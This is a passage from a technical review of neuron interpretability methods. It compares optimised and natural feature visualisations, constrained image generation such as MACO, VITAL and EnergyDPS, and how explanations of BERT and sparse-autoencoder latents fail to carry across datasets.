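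| Examples shown | Optimised | Natural |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One strongly activating image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72% | 91% |

Experts did no better than people without a background in the field. Natural examples also did better for channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret.

The result favours natural examples for a practical purpose, but the task suited them because the test photographs came from the same dataset and the same extremes of the ranking. If all the top photographs for a channel show dogs on lawns, a person can pick the right test photograph without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the lawn. Predicting activations in the middle of the range, or on photographs from other datasets, would be a harder test of understanding.

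The 82% also seems to contradict the theorem that nobody can tell whether an activation will be near the maximum or the minimum. Geirhos and colleagues answer that people can happen to read some functions correctly, but for each of these there is another function with the same extremes that they would read wrongly, and nobody knows in advance which one they are looking at. This is correct about the space of all functions. But most of the channels in the main experiment were a random sample from a trained network, and people were right about them four times out of five. That is some evidence that training more often produces functions that people read correctly, at least when telling very high activations from very low ones.

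Limiting the activation of optimised images was not enough to make them informative. The tenfold gap in activation between optimised and natural images might have made the optimised ones hard to read, so Borowski and colleagues stopped the search once the activation matched that of the natural images. The resulting pictures had much less contrast, hardly resembled anything meaningful and looked no more natural than the fully optimised images.

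### Causes and things that accompany them

The layer test doesn't affect the argument that a search can separate the causes of a neuron's response from things that merely accompany those causes. Nguyen and colleagues made this argument with the lawn-mower neuron, and Olah and colleagues made it in 2017.

This reasoning holds for the optimised image. If the search raised the activation by drawing grass, grass contributed to the activation there, whatever path the signal took through the earlier layers. Applying the conclusion to photographs requires further argument, because adding grass to a photograph may have less effect, or none, if the network processes the two kinds of image differently. The search can also add things that raise the activation only slightly, and the finished image doesn't show which these are.

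Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people gain this causal knowledge from optimised images. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering part of it. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

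Fifty people recruited online took part in each condition. Those who saw optimised images were right 67% of the time, and those who saw natural photographs or other natural alternatives scored between 66% and 67%. People who saw no examples still scored 60%, presumably because they could guess that the patch over the main object mattered more. One alternative, photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, should have made the cause obvious but did no better than the rest.

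So optimised images gave people no measurable advantage in finding causes, where the images were supposed to help most. But an advantage would have been hard to detect in this experiment. All the examples together raised accuracy by only about seven points, and each patch covered 90 × 90 pixels, about a sixth of a standard 224 × 224 image. Such a patch can hide a whole face, so the task could seldom separate the effect of the eyes from that of the face around them.

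The two human studies also make it harder to attribute the advantage of natural examples to the processing difference. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people do worse with optimised images because the network processes those images differently. If that made the images misleading, we would expect people to do worse with them in the patch experiment too, but they did not. People may find it easier to match a photograph to other photographs.

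### The layer comparison on newer methods

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeats the comparison for a method that starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen neuron, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in an earlier layer. The paper correlates the activations of the resulting images with those of natural photographs of the same class. Ordinary optimised images again showed low similarity. The exaggerated photographs showed much higher similarity, and on average their activations were closer to those of natural photographs of the class than the natural photographs' activations were to one another.

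The method itself accounts for part of this success, because the image begins as a photograph and the penalty keeps its activations close to the photograph's. A very strong penalty gave excellent scores in early layers and worse ones in later layers, while removing the penalty moved the scores back towards those of ordinary optimised images. A moderate penalty did best. Copying the starting photograph does not fully explain the high scores, since the images could resemble the class as a whole without staying especially close to that photograph.

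It is a little odd for an image to score higher than real photographs on a measure of naturalness. This is plausibly because an exaggerated photograph has more of the features its class shares and fewer of those peculiar to one picture, so it correlates well with every member of the class, much as an average face resembles most faces. Such an image could be a good guide to how the network typically processes the class, even if no camera would produce it. A two-sided version of the layer test, like the two-sided tests for cross-entropy, would flag such an image.

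The result does show that optimisation need not produce low scores. Ordinary feature visualisation starts from noise and has no constraint to keep it near natural activations, so its failure in the first two thirds of Inception-V1 may be due more to those two choices than to raising an activation in itself.

Evidence on more recent architectures comes from a related problem, *feature attribution*, which means finding which parts of an input led to a network's output. One way to do this is to optimise a map of the important parts. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) checks such maps by applying them to an entirely black image. A black image contains no evidence for any class, so the map should not be able to produce the target class. Maps optimised without constraints produced it 99.5% of the time in DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, and 100% of the time in ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional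 network. A constrained version reduced both rates to 0.1%. The unconstrained maps were evidently acting as inputs themselves, activating the class without the photograph. This suggests that newer networks are open to the same kind of artificial evidence as Inception-V1, although the check differs from the layer test and targeted an output class rather than a neuron inside the network.

### Images from generative models

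A network may also respond normally to generated images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) wanted to test neuron explanations with pictures from a text-to-image model, so they first checked whether classifiers react to such pictures as they do to photographs. They used four networks trained on ImageNet, including a vision transformer and GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1). For each network, they picked 50 classes at random, generated 50 pictures of each class from its name, and recorded the activation of that class's output neuron.

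They measured the difference as

(mean on generated images − mean on photographs) / standard deviation on photographs.

In all four networks, the median was slightly above zero, so the generated pictures activated the neurons a little more than photographs did. The difference was small compared with its variation across classes, and the two sets of activations overlapped strongly. By contrast, optimised images activated the channels that Borowski and colleagues tested about ten times as strongly as natural images did.

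The comparison shows that synthetic images need not push a neuron out of its natural range. It does not show this for images made by activation maximisation, because nobody had optimised these pictures to activate any neuron. The text-to-image model generated them from class names, in the style of the photographs it was trained on. A generated picture can therefore test an existing explanation, but it won't reveal an unexpected pattern that the neuron responds to unless someone thinks to prompt for it.

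Kopf and colleagues also measured only the output neurons. Ordinary optimised images activate those neurons strongly too, and in the layer test even these images came closest to photographs in the last layers. A normal activation at the output doesn't show how the earlier layers produced it. Researchers could run the layer test on generated pictures without changing the procedure, and a high score in the first two thirds of Inception-V1 would be much better evidence that the network processes these pictures as it processes photographs.

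## Methods that keep optimised inputs close to natural data

Researchers have tried four ways of optimising images for high activation while keeping them as close as possible to real photographs. They penalise images that look unnatural, fix an image's frequency statistics at natural values, match the activations of real photographs, or produce the image with a generative model.

Finding the smallest possible departure from natural data requires a way to measure departure. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) choose a measure and derive the best possible solution under it, a standard for judging the practical methods.

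### The smallest departure for a required activation

Zhou and colleagues explain a neuron with a distribution of inputs, q, instead of a single input. Inputs drawn from q should activate the neuron strongly, and q should stay close to the natural distribution p. They measure closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over inputs x drawn from q, which is zero when q and p are the same. If q keeps a fraction of natural inputs and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that fraction, so it is 0.69 nats if q keeps half of them and 4.6 nats if it keeps 1%.

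Let s(x) be the neuron's activation, and suppose its mean under q must be at least m, which is higher than its natural mean. The distribution with the smallest divergence is then

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is the positive number that brings the mean to m. Every extra unit of activation multiplies an input's probability by the same factor, e^β.

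To see why nothing does better, take any other distribution r. Its divergence from p is

KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖q) + β × (mean activation under r) − ln Z.

If r meets the requirement, the middle term is at least βm, its value for q. The first term is zero only if r is q, so every other such r gives a larger total.

Suppose natural inputs are single numbers x from a standard normal distribution, the activation is x itself, and the required mean is 3. Multiplying the normal density by exp(βx) shifts it right by β without changing its shape. A mean of 3 therefore requires β = 3, and the divergence is 3²/2 = 4.5 nats.

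Collecting top dataset examples is closer to *truncation*, which discards every input below a threshold. For the remaining inputs to average 3, the threshold has to be about 2.69. Only 0.353% of natural inputs exceed it, so the KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the natural one is −ln 0.00353, or about 5.6 nats.

| Activation | Natural inputs | Reweighted | Truncated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
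| Below 2.69 | 99.65% | 38% | 0% |
| 2.69 to 3 | 0.22% | 12% | 62% |
| 3 to 4 | 0.13% | 34% | 37% |
| Above 4 | 0.003% | 16% | 1% |

Most of the inputs that truncation keeps lie just above the threshold, so the selection is unstable. Raising the required mean from 3 to 3.1 raises the threshold to 2.80 and removes 28% of the inputs that had passed. The same change moves only 4% of the probability in the reweighted distribution. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small change of threshold can make a neuron seem to respond to something different.

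Reweighting has an advantage only when the requirement is stated as a mean. In the example, 38% of the reweighted inputs fall below 2.69. If a researcher needs every input to exceed some activation, truncation is the closest solution, as Zhou and colleagues also prove. They call a small divergence "interpretability", but that is an assumption about people that the proofs don't cover.

### Why a single best input can be atypical

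Activation maximisation searches for a single input rather than a distribution. In the example, no input maximises the activation, because x has no upper limit. Adding ln p(x) to βx gives a sum that is highest at x = 3, the peak of the reweighted distribution. In one dimension, this peak is also a typical value.

When inputs consist of many numbers, the most probable input under the reweighted distribution is no longer a typical sample from it. Suppose an input consists of 5,120 independent standard normal numbers and the activation is the first of them. Reweighting the natural distribution p towards high activations raises the first number's average to 3 and leaves the others varying as before. A sample still lies about 71.6 from the origin, in the same thin shell as typical natural inputs, but the most probable input is 3 followed by 5,119 zeros, which lies only 3 from the origin. In an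 image, this would be like drawing the pattern the neuron responds to without the ordinary variation that fills the rest of a photograph. A perfect search for the most probable input would return this result even if p were known exactly.

The fluency penalty in EPO has the same form. For a prompt of n tokens, maximising f − λ × CE is equivalent to maximising ln p + (n/λ)f, so n/λ corresponds to β. EPO searches for the prompt that maximises this objective rather than sampling from the distribution.

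### Handmade penalties and fixed frequencies

In most image searches p is unknown, so the search maximises s(x) − λR(x), where R is a hand-designed penalty and −λR(x) stands in for log p(x). One common penalty is *total variation*, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. It is a crude measure of how natural an image is, since it is lowest for a blank image.

Penalties on fine detail also remove genuine edges, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023). Olah and colleagues' 2017 method instead favours coarse patterns during the search and repeatedly shifts, rotates or rescales the image, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep their activation. Fel and colleagues found that this method fails on modern networks. Images made this way for the 1,000 classes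 of a vision transformer contained far more fine grain than photographs do. They did not see this problem in older networks such as VGG.

Fel and colleagues' method, *MACO*, uses the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine grain. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images and lets the search change only the phases. This prevents the image from accumulating excess fine grain, and there is no penalty weight to tune. They chose phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

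They tested the resulting images on six other classifiers. Images made from a network called ResNetV2 were assigned to the intended class 82% to 97% of the time, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. They also gave 174 people Zimmermann and colleagues' task with partly covered photographs. People did better with MACO's images than with the 2017 method's, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no images. The study covered only output neurons and did not include natural examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images help people as much as natural examples do.

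MACO's results also show a trade-off between a high class output and closeness to natural images. On one vision transformer, its images raised the class output to 5.1. Removing the random crops, the added noise and the mask over unimportant areas raised the output to 11.7 but moved the images further from photographs of the class.

Natural magnitudes alone do not make an image look natural, because an image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise. Fixing the magnitudes can also be too strict a constraint. When *Feature Accentuation* fixed them to those of each search's starting photograph, the results were still slightly noisier and lower in contrast than when the search could change the magnitudes too. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may need unnatural magnitudes to show what a network relies on.

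### Matching the activations of real images

VITAL, a method by Görgün and colleagues, adjusts an image until its activations in a few layers have the same distribution as those of reference images. For a class neuron, the references are random photographs of the class. For an inner neuron, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

The comparison pairs generated and reference activations by rank, from smallest to largest. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 0, 9, 8 and 7 in the generated image, and the reference values are 0, 0, 1 and 9. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 9, 1 and 0, and the mean squared error is (0 + 0 + 49 + 49) / 4 = 24.5. The search can reduce this error by keeping the strongest response and weakening the other two, which removes repeated patterns. The remaining pattern can appear anywhere because the pairing ignores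 position. VITAL can also weight each activation by its relevance to the chosen neuron, so that a background that merely accompanies the right object has less influence.

VITAL images are much easier to recognise than MACO images. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of its own VITAL images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of its MACO images. CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, recognised 66.6% of the VITAL images, 12.9% of the MACO images and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study of 58 people, participants' own descriptions of the images were closest to the class name when the images came from VITAL.

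The 29.4% is hard to reconcile with the high recognition rates that Fel and colleagues report for MACO. Fel and colleagues used a different network and images 512 pixels wide, while Görgün and colleagues ran MACO at 224 pixels. The comparison may therefore understate what MACO can do.

A more basic problem is that VITAL starts from natural reference images and produces an image that resembles them. If the references omit something the neuron responds to, the image will probably omit it too. In one part of the human study, participants rated how closely an inner neuron's image matched its reference images, which is nearly what the method optimises. VITAL would presumably do well in the layer test for the same reason. A VITAL image usefully summarises the top dataset examples, but it is weak independent evidence for an explanation based on them.

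### Drawing images with a generative model

The most direct way to stay near natural images is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. Nguyen and colleagues did this in 2016 with a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. They changed the code rather than the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, and limited each number in the code to the range that real photographs produce.

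Realistic detail in the images could come from the generator rather than the neuron. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 normal classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled for the first classifier, their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. The same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the altered classes, and mostly normal pictures for the others. So the generator did not impose natural structure on everything. But these neurons had to detect the alteration to tell an altered class from its normal counterpart, which made the alteration unusually easy for the search to find.

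A generator can still hide what a classifier responds to. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, used a text-to-image *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into a picture in several steps, guided by a prompt. Their search adjusts free vectors in the prompt and draws new noise at each step of the search, so that the prompt's success can't depend on one particular starting pattern. For a classifier's "bee" output, the method produced flowers without a bee, while the 2016 generator produced bees. For "dog sled", it produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled.

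The flower picture shows that flowers are enough to raise the bee output. The picture of a bee doesn't show this, even if the classifier depends just as much on the flower beneath the bee. A more realistic image of the class can therefore explain the classifier less well. But DiffExplainer's search was unstable, and some random starts gave unclear images.

Prompts also restrict the search to images that the text model can specify. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises real words instead of free vectors, which makes the prompts readable but restricts the search further. When Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on a latent that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, its best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. They tested a competing method themselves, and this result comes from one latent, so it shows only that such a failure can happen.

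Other recent methods work in the compressed space that many generators use for images. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches this space for images that activate features inside a diffusion model, starting from an image made by steering the model towards the feature. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) arranges such a space so that images expected to raise a brain region's response lie around one point and images expected to lower it lie around another. Using a separate point for lowering the response reduced it more, in every region reported, than moving in the exact opposite direction from images that raise it. What suppresses a response may therefore not be the exact opposite of what excites it.

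### EnergyDPS

Zhou and colleagues built *EnergyDPS* to draw samples from p(x) exp(βs(x)). An image diffusion model that needs no prompt stands in for p. At each step, the model predicts the finished picture from the current noisy one. EnergyDPS then adjusts the noisy picture slightly in the direction that raises the activation on that prediction, and the usual denoising continues. Starting from different noise gives different pictures.

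This method only approximates the reweighted distribution. The exact correction at each noise level depends on a ratio of probabilities that nobody can compute for real images, so the method uses the activation on the predicted image instead. In the DINOv3 experiment, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the guidance whenever the activation passed a set limit, which departs further from the formula. They could compare the divergences of different methods only in a two-dimensional example with a known p, where EnergyDPS had the smallest divergence.

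The main experiment used 100 randomly chosen latents from a variant of a sparse autoencoder trained on DINOv3, a recent image model. Zhou and colleagues tuned each method so that its images matched the activation of the top four photographs. The average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 16.5 for MACO and 15.3 for DiffExplainer. Four people and two AI models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, then saw four images at a time without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear the common feature was from 1 to 4.

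| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

Zhou and colleagues report average human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer. These figures match the averages for only the first three raters. The averages for all four are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79. Every rater preferred EnergyDPS, but the size of its lead over MACO depends heavily on the third rater, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score. Without that rater, the lead shrinks from 0.86 to 0.30.

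Zhou and colleagues' MACO baseline may also differ from the method Fel and colleagues published. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search that changes pixels directly, whereas the published method fixes the magnitudes and changes only the phases.

The ratings measure whether four pictures share a clear theme, not whether that theme is what activates the latent. Four pictures that clearly shared the wrong theme would still score 4, because nobody had a correct description to compare with and no rater had to predict the latent's activation on a new photograph.

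The scale also gives correct results low scores when neurons are polysemantic. If a neuron responds to cat faces and car bodies, faithful samples should include both, and a rater will see no common theme. When GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 single neurons and 100 latents, the neurons averaged 2.24 and the latents 2.90. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that single neurons mix several things, which fits earlier work, but a low score could also come from a failed search.

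### What a natural prior hides and adds

In the formula, an input with a natural probability of zero stays at zero however strongly it activates the neuron. Very rare inputs can also be missing from the samples. Suppose one kind of picture has a natural probability of one in a thousand and an activation of 8, while an odd pattern has a probability of one in a trillion and an activation of 20. At β = 1, the odd pattern appears about once for every 6,100 pictures of the first kind. At β = 2, it appears about 26 times as often as they do. A researcher who samples only at β = 1 would probably never see the odd pattern, even though it activates the neuron more than twice as strongly. A real generator may be unable to produce the pattern at any β.

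Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can miss unnatural evidence that affects the model. When they replaced their general diffusion model with one trained only on 70,000 pictures of faces, one automatic image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior distorts the explanation. Quality scores test this only indirectly, since a sharp picture of a face could still misrepresent a latent that has nothing to do with faces.

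Even a perfect prior adds detail that doesn't affect the neuron. The factor exp(βs(x)) depends only on the activation, so two inputs with the same activation keep their natural relative probabilities. If lawn mowers nearly always stand on grass, samples for a neuron that responds only to the mower will still contain grass. The samples therefore lose optimisation's main advantage over dataset examples. Perfect samples would be like photographs drawn from an unlimited dataset, weighted towards high activations. They could fill gaps in a small dataset, but like its top examples, they would leave it unclear whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass.

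Comparing images from two generators trained on different data would help identify details that a generator added. If the grass appears with only one of them, it probably came from that generator. If it appears with both, they may both have learned from photographs to add it, so someone still has to remove the grass and measure the activation.

### Tight and loose constraints

A tight constraint is useful for studying what a neuron responds to in ordinary photographs. It keeps the search away from behaviour that only extreme inputs bring out, such as that of the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues added above the natural range. For this question, the activation should also stay near values that natural images reach, as it did in the DINOv3 experiment.

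Testing whether any input at all can activate a neuron requires a loose constraint, because an attacker can submit an unnatural image and a network may contain a hidden response that no photograph triggers. A strange image with a high activation is a finding in this case, and a prior that removes it defeats the purpose. Looking for a classifier's unwanted shortcuts requires an intermediate constraint. If a classifier uses flowers to recognise bees, for example, the search must be free to leave out the bee, but the shortcut is easier to identify if the flower still looks like a flower.

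The strength of the constraint can be varied. Zhou and colleagues sampled one latent at several activation levels. At low levels the images showed green surfaces and tennis-court-like lines, often with no ball. At high levels they consistently showed a tennis ball, while the surroundings varied. Someone who saw only the images from the highest levels would have called it a tennis-ball latent and missed what it responds to at lower activations. Higher levels also took the samples further from natural images. For another latent, a standard measure of distance between sets of images was 0.3 for two unguided sets, 30 when the guided samples had a mean activation of 6, and 65 when the mean was 16.

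## How far an explanation carries from one dataset to another

An explanation can fail on natural text from a different source than the examples it was based on. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) by looking for the same neurons' top dataset examples in four collections of English sentences.

### One neuron, three explanations

BERT's final layer represents a whole sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron, at a special token. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed these activations for 624,712 sentences from several collections, without training the model further. They then read the sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from three of the collections suggested three different explanations.

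| Collection | Size | What the top sentences had in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia, prepared for a question-answering task | 58,645 | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Sentences from online novels | 198,085 | A character takes out a document, a card or a walkie-talkie |

Someone who had scanned only the Quora questions would have had no reason to doubt that the neuron responds to questions about songs.

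To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that several of them shared. Two people annotated each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and in only 14% of the random sets. The patterns changed with the collection, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average comes from a small sample of only five to eight sets of top examples per collection.

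Random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets of top examples. A clear theme in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that training gave the neuron a particular function.

### Why the patterns changed

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each collection covers only a narrow part of English. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's activations, with high accuracy. The Quora question and the line from a novel that lie furthest along the same direction are therefore in different regions of the activation space.

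The strength of the top activations also differed between collections. For each neuron and each pair of collections, the researchers compared the ranges of the top ten activations, which overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the other 62%, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. An explanation based on the collection with lower activations then describes the middle of the neuron's range, even though it comes from that collection's top examples.

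Another proposed cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction may be neighbours, and neighbours share a topic even when the direction is unrelated to it. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a neuron's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026, where 1 is complete overlap) than when they had not (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both figures are so low that it's hard to say how much of the effect closeness explains.

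The annotators were the third cause. One recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, so some of the patterns may have been the annotator's own interpretation.

A few strange sentences probably did not cause the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But the illusion remained after the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of the questions.

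Some directions kept a meaning across all four collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one collection, it did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.6% of pairs, the frequency rose steadily in all four collections or fell steadily in all four. Given the rates in single collections, this would happen for only about 0.06% of pairs if the collections had nothing in common. Still, most of the trends found in one collection don't hold in the other three.

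"Illusion" may be too strong a word for neuron 221. If the neuron is polysemantic, it may respond to song questions, dated events and people taking things out of their pockets, in which case each explanation is incomplete rather than false. Testing the neuron on sentences about the meaning of songs from another source would help to settle this. If they activate it as strongly as the Quora questions do, the song explanation is correct but incomplete. If they don't, the neuron was responding to something else in those questions, perhaps their nested quotation marks, a feature shared by the top sentences of several other neurons.

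### Image networks and mixed collections

Image networks have the same problem. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained 123 neurons of a scene classifier with NetDissect, which compares a neuron's activations with objects that people have labelled in photographs. They ran it separately on two photograph collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 neurons received very different labels. For example, NetDissect labelled neuron 239 "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

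They suspect that the cause is a difference in how often objects appear in each dataset. Dogs, for example, are in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Polysemantic neurons are a less likely explanation, because the label from one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's threshold in the other.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a dataset that resembles the model's training data. This is sensible, but it would not have settled the question for neuron 221, because BERT was trained on both Wikipedia and novels.

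Another option is to mix sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token, using the Pile, which combines many smaller collections. The top prompts for each case came from at least two of these collections, so the results are less likely to reflect a quirk of one. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum in only one kind of text. Judging by the BERT results, this could be common. If the activation ranges of two collections don't overlap, a pooled list of ten top examples will contain sentences from only one. Keeping a separate list for each source avoids this.

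### Descriptions of SAE latents on new text

In the most direct recent test, *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained an SAE on a text encoder's representations of medical passages and questions. The SAE has 3,072 latents, of which at most 64 are active on any text. A language model wrote a description of each latent from its top five passages, its top five questions and two passages on which the latent was inactive, all from one corpus, CURE. The same language model then read only the description and a new text, and estimated the probability that the latent would be active on that text.

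For each latent, the test used up to three texts where the latent was among the 20 strongest and up to three where it was inactive. The table shows the average correlation between the estimates and the truth, where guessing would score 0.

| Corpus | Kind of text | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CURE (source of the descriptions) | Research literature | 0.44 |
| MIRIAD | Research literature | 0.33 |
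| Bioinformatics | Online questions, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.29 |
| Medical Sciences | Online questions, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.29 |
| NFCorpus | Nutrition questions, mostly research literature | 0.26 |
| Biology | Online questions, web pages and Wikipedia | 0.23 |

The descriptions kept between half and three quarters of their correlation on the new corpora. A list of each latent's characteristic words did about as well as the written descriptions, and raw examples did worse everywhere. Five medical experts did much better than the language model, with a correlation of 0.81 and 27 of 30 passages right. However, the latents in their test came from the 60 that had scored highest.

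The scores may drop because the latents respond to different things in the new corpora, or because the language model finds the new texts harder to judge. Writing new descriptions from each corpus would distinguish these causes. If descriptions written from NFCorpus also scored 0.26 on NFCorpus, the drop would not come from using the old descriptions on a new corpus.

Related studies test whether a latent that tracks a property in one dataset still does so in another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that these latents transferred inconsistently. Linear classifiers on the model's full activations did better than the latents on the original dataset, but their results on new datasets also varied widely. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports tests on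 eight datasets with distribution shifts, such as translated text or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On these, classifiers based on a single latent often did worse than logistic regression on the full activations.

New combinations of familiar concepts, like the weekday names and DNA in the hypothetical two-neuron model, also cause problems. In a toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), SAEs failed to recover the concepts behind an unseen combination, even after training with the correct values. *Sparse coding*, which solves a separate optimisation problem for every input instead of computing the latents in one pass, recovered them all. So a latent's value can be wrong on new data because the SAE computes it in one pass, even if the latent's direction is right.

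### Adjusting the dictionary to new text

An SAE has an *encoder*, which computes each latent's activation, and a *decoder*, or dictionary, which holds the direction each latent contributes when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that the decoder becomes out of date on new text because the model's activations then vary along different directions.

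To measure this, they found the 64 directions that carry most of the model's activation on a given kind of text, and compared the space these span with the space spanned by the decoder's 64 main directions. A distance of 0 means the two spaces are identical, and 11.3 means they have nothing in common. The comparison covered both SAEs and *transcoders*, which work like SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input.

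| GPT-2 Small | Text like the training data | Newer web text | Financial filings | Prompts meant to cause hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| SAE | 9.8 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The transcoder fits the argument well, but the SAE's decoder was already far from the model's main directions on familiar text, so the new text accounts for little of the SAE's mismatch.

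The *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* (GAE) rotates the decoder's directions into the space that the new text's activations occupy, then refits them to reconstruct those activations more accurately. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors and takes under three seconds on the two smaller models.

Lim and colleagues tested whether the latents that seem most important for a prediction really are. They removed the 32 most important latents, measured how far the model's score for the target token fell, and divided this by the size of the change when they removed every latent. These are the results for the GPT-2 transcoder:

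| Text | Original | Retrained on the new text | GAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newer web text | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Financial filings | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| Hallucination prompts | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

GAE did best in all three cases, though a method that adds a second dictionary for the errors of the first came within 5% of it. The gain on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, was tiny, from 0.789 to 0.794.

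A higher ratio may not always mean a more faithful explanation. A ratio of 1.62 means that removing 32 latents lowers the target's score by more than removing all of them, so the remaining latents were lowering the score. The researchers also chose GAE's settings for each kind of text partly by this ratio, although on separate prompts. The distance between the spaces can't fully explain the ratio. On the hallucination prompts, the rotation alone reduced the distance to zero, but the ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.44 and recovered only with the refit.

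GAE doesn't change the encoder, so each latent responds to the same inputs, and a description of those inputs is no better or worse after the adjustment. But the account of the latent's effect on the output does change. On a prompt where GPT-2 predicts "American", the three selected latents together appeared to favour other words over nationalities with the original decoder, but nationalities over other words with the adjusted one. This result comes from one prompt, and Lim and colleagues note that keeping the activations fixed doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning.

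### A guarantee for data from one source

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) analyse how well an explanation's match with a neuron on one dataset predicts the match on new data from the same source. They treat explanation as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches human labels, while explaining a neuron means looking for a human label that matches part of the network. Error bounds from learning theory therefore also apply to neuron explanations.

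Suppose a neuron counts as active on the 5% of inputs that activate it most. A concept's *accuracy* is the share of inputs on which the neuron is active exactly when the concept is present. For one concept and n independent examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the measured accuracy is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ.

Choosing the best of m candidates makes a lucky measurement more likely. The chance that at least one of the m measurements is too far off is at most the sum of their separate chances, so δ has to shrink to δ/m. The bound becomes

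√(ln(2m/δ) / 2n).

With 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, 2m/δ is 40,000, and its logarithm is 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.00053, and the square root is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. If the winning concept has a measured accuracy of 96%, its true accuracy is at least 93.7%. Another candidate may be better by up to 4.6 points, because the winning concept's measured accuracy could be 2.3 points too high and the other candidate's 2.3 points too low.

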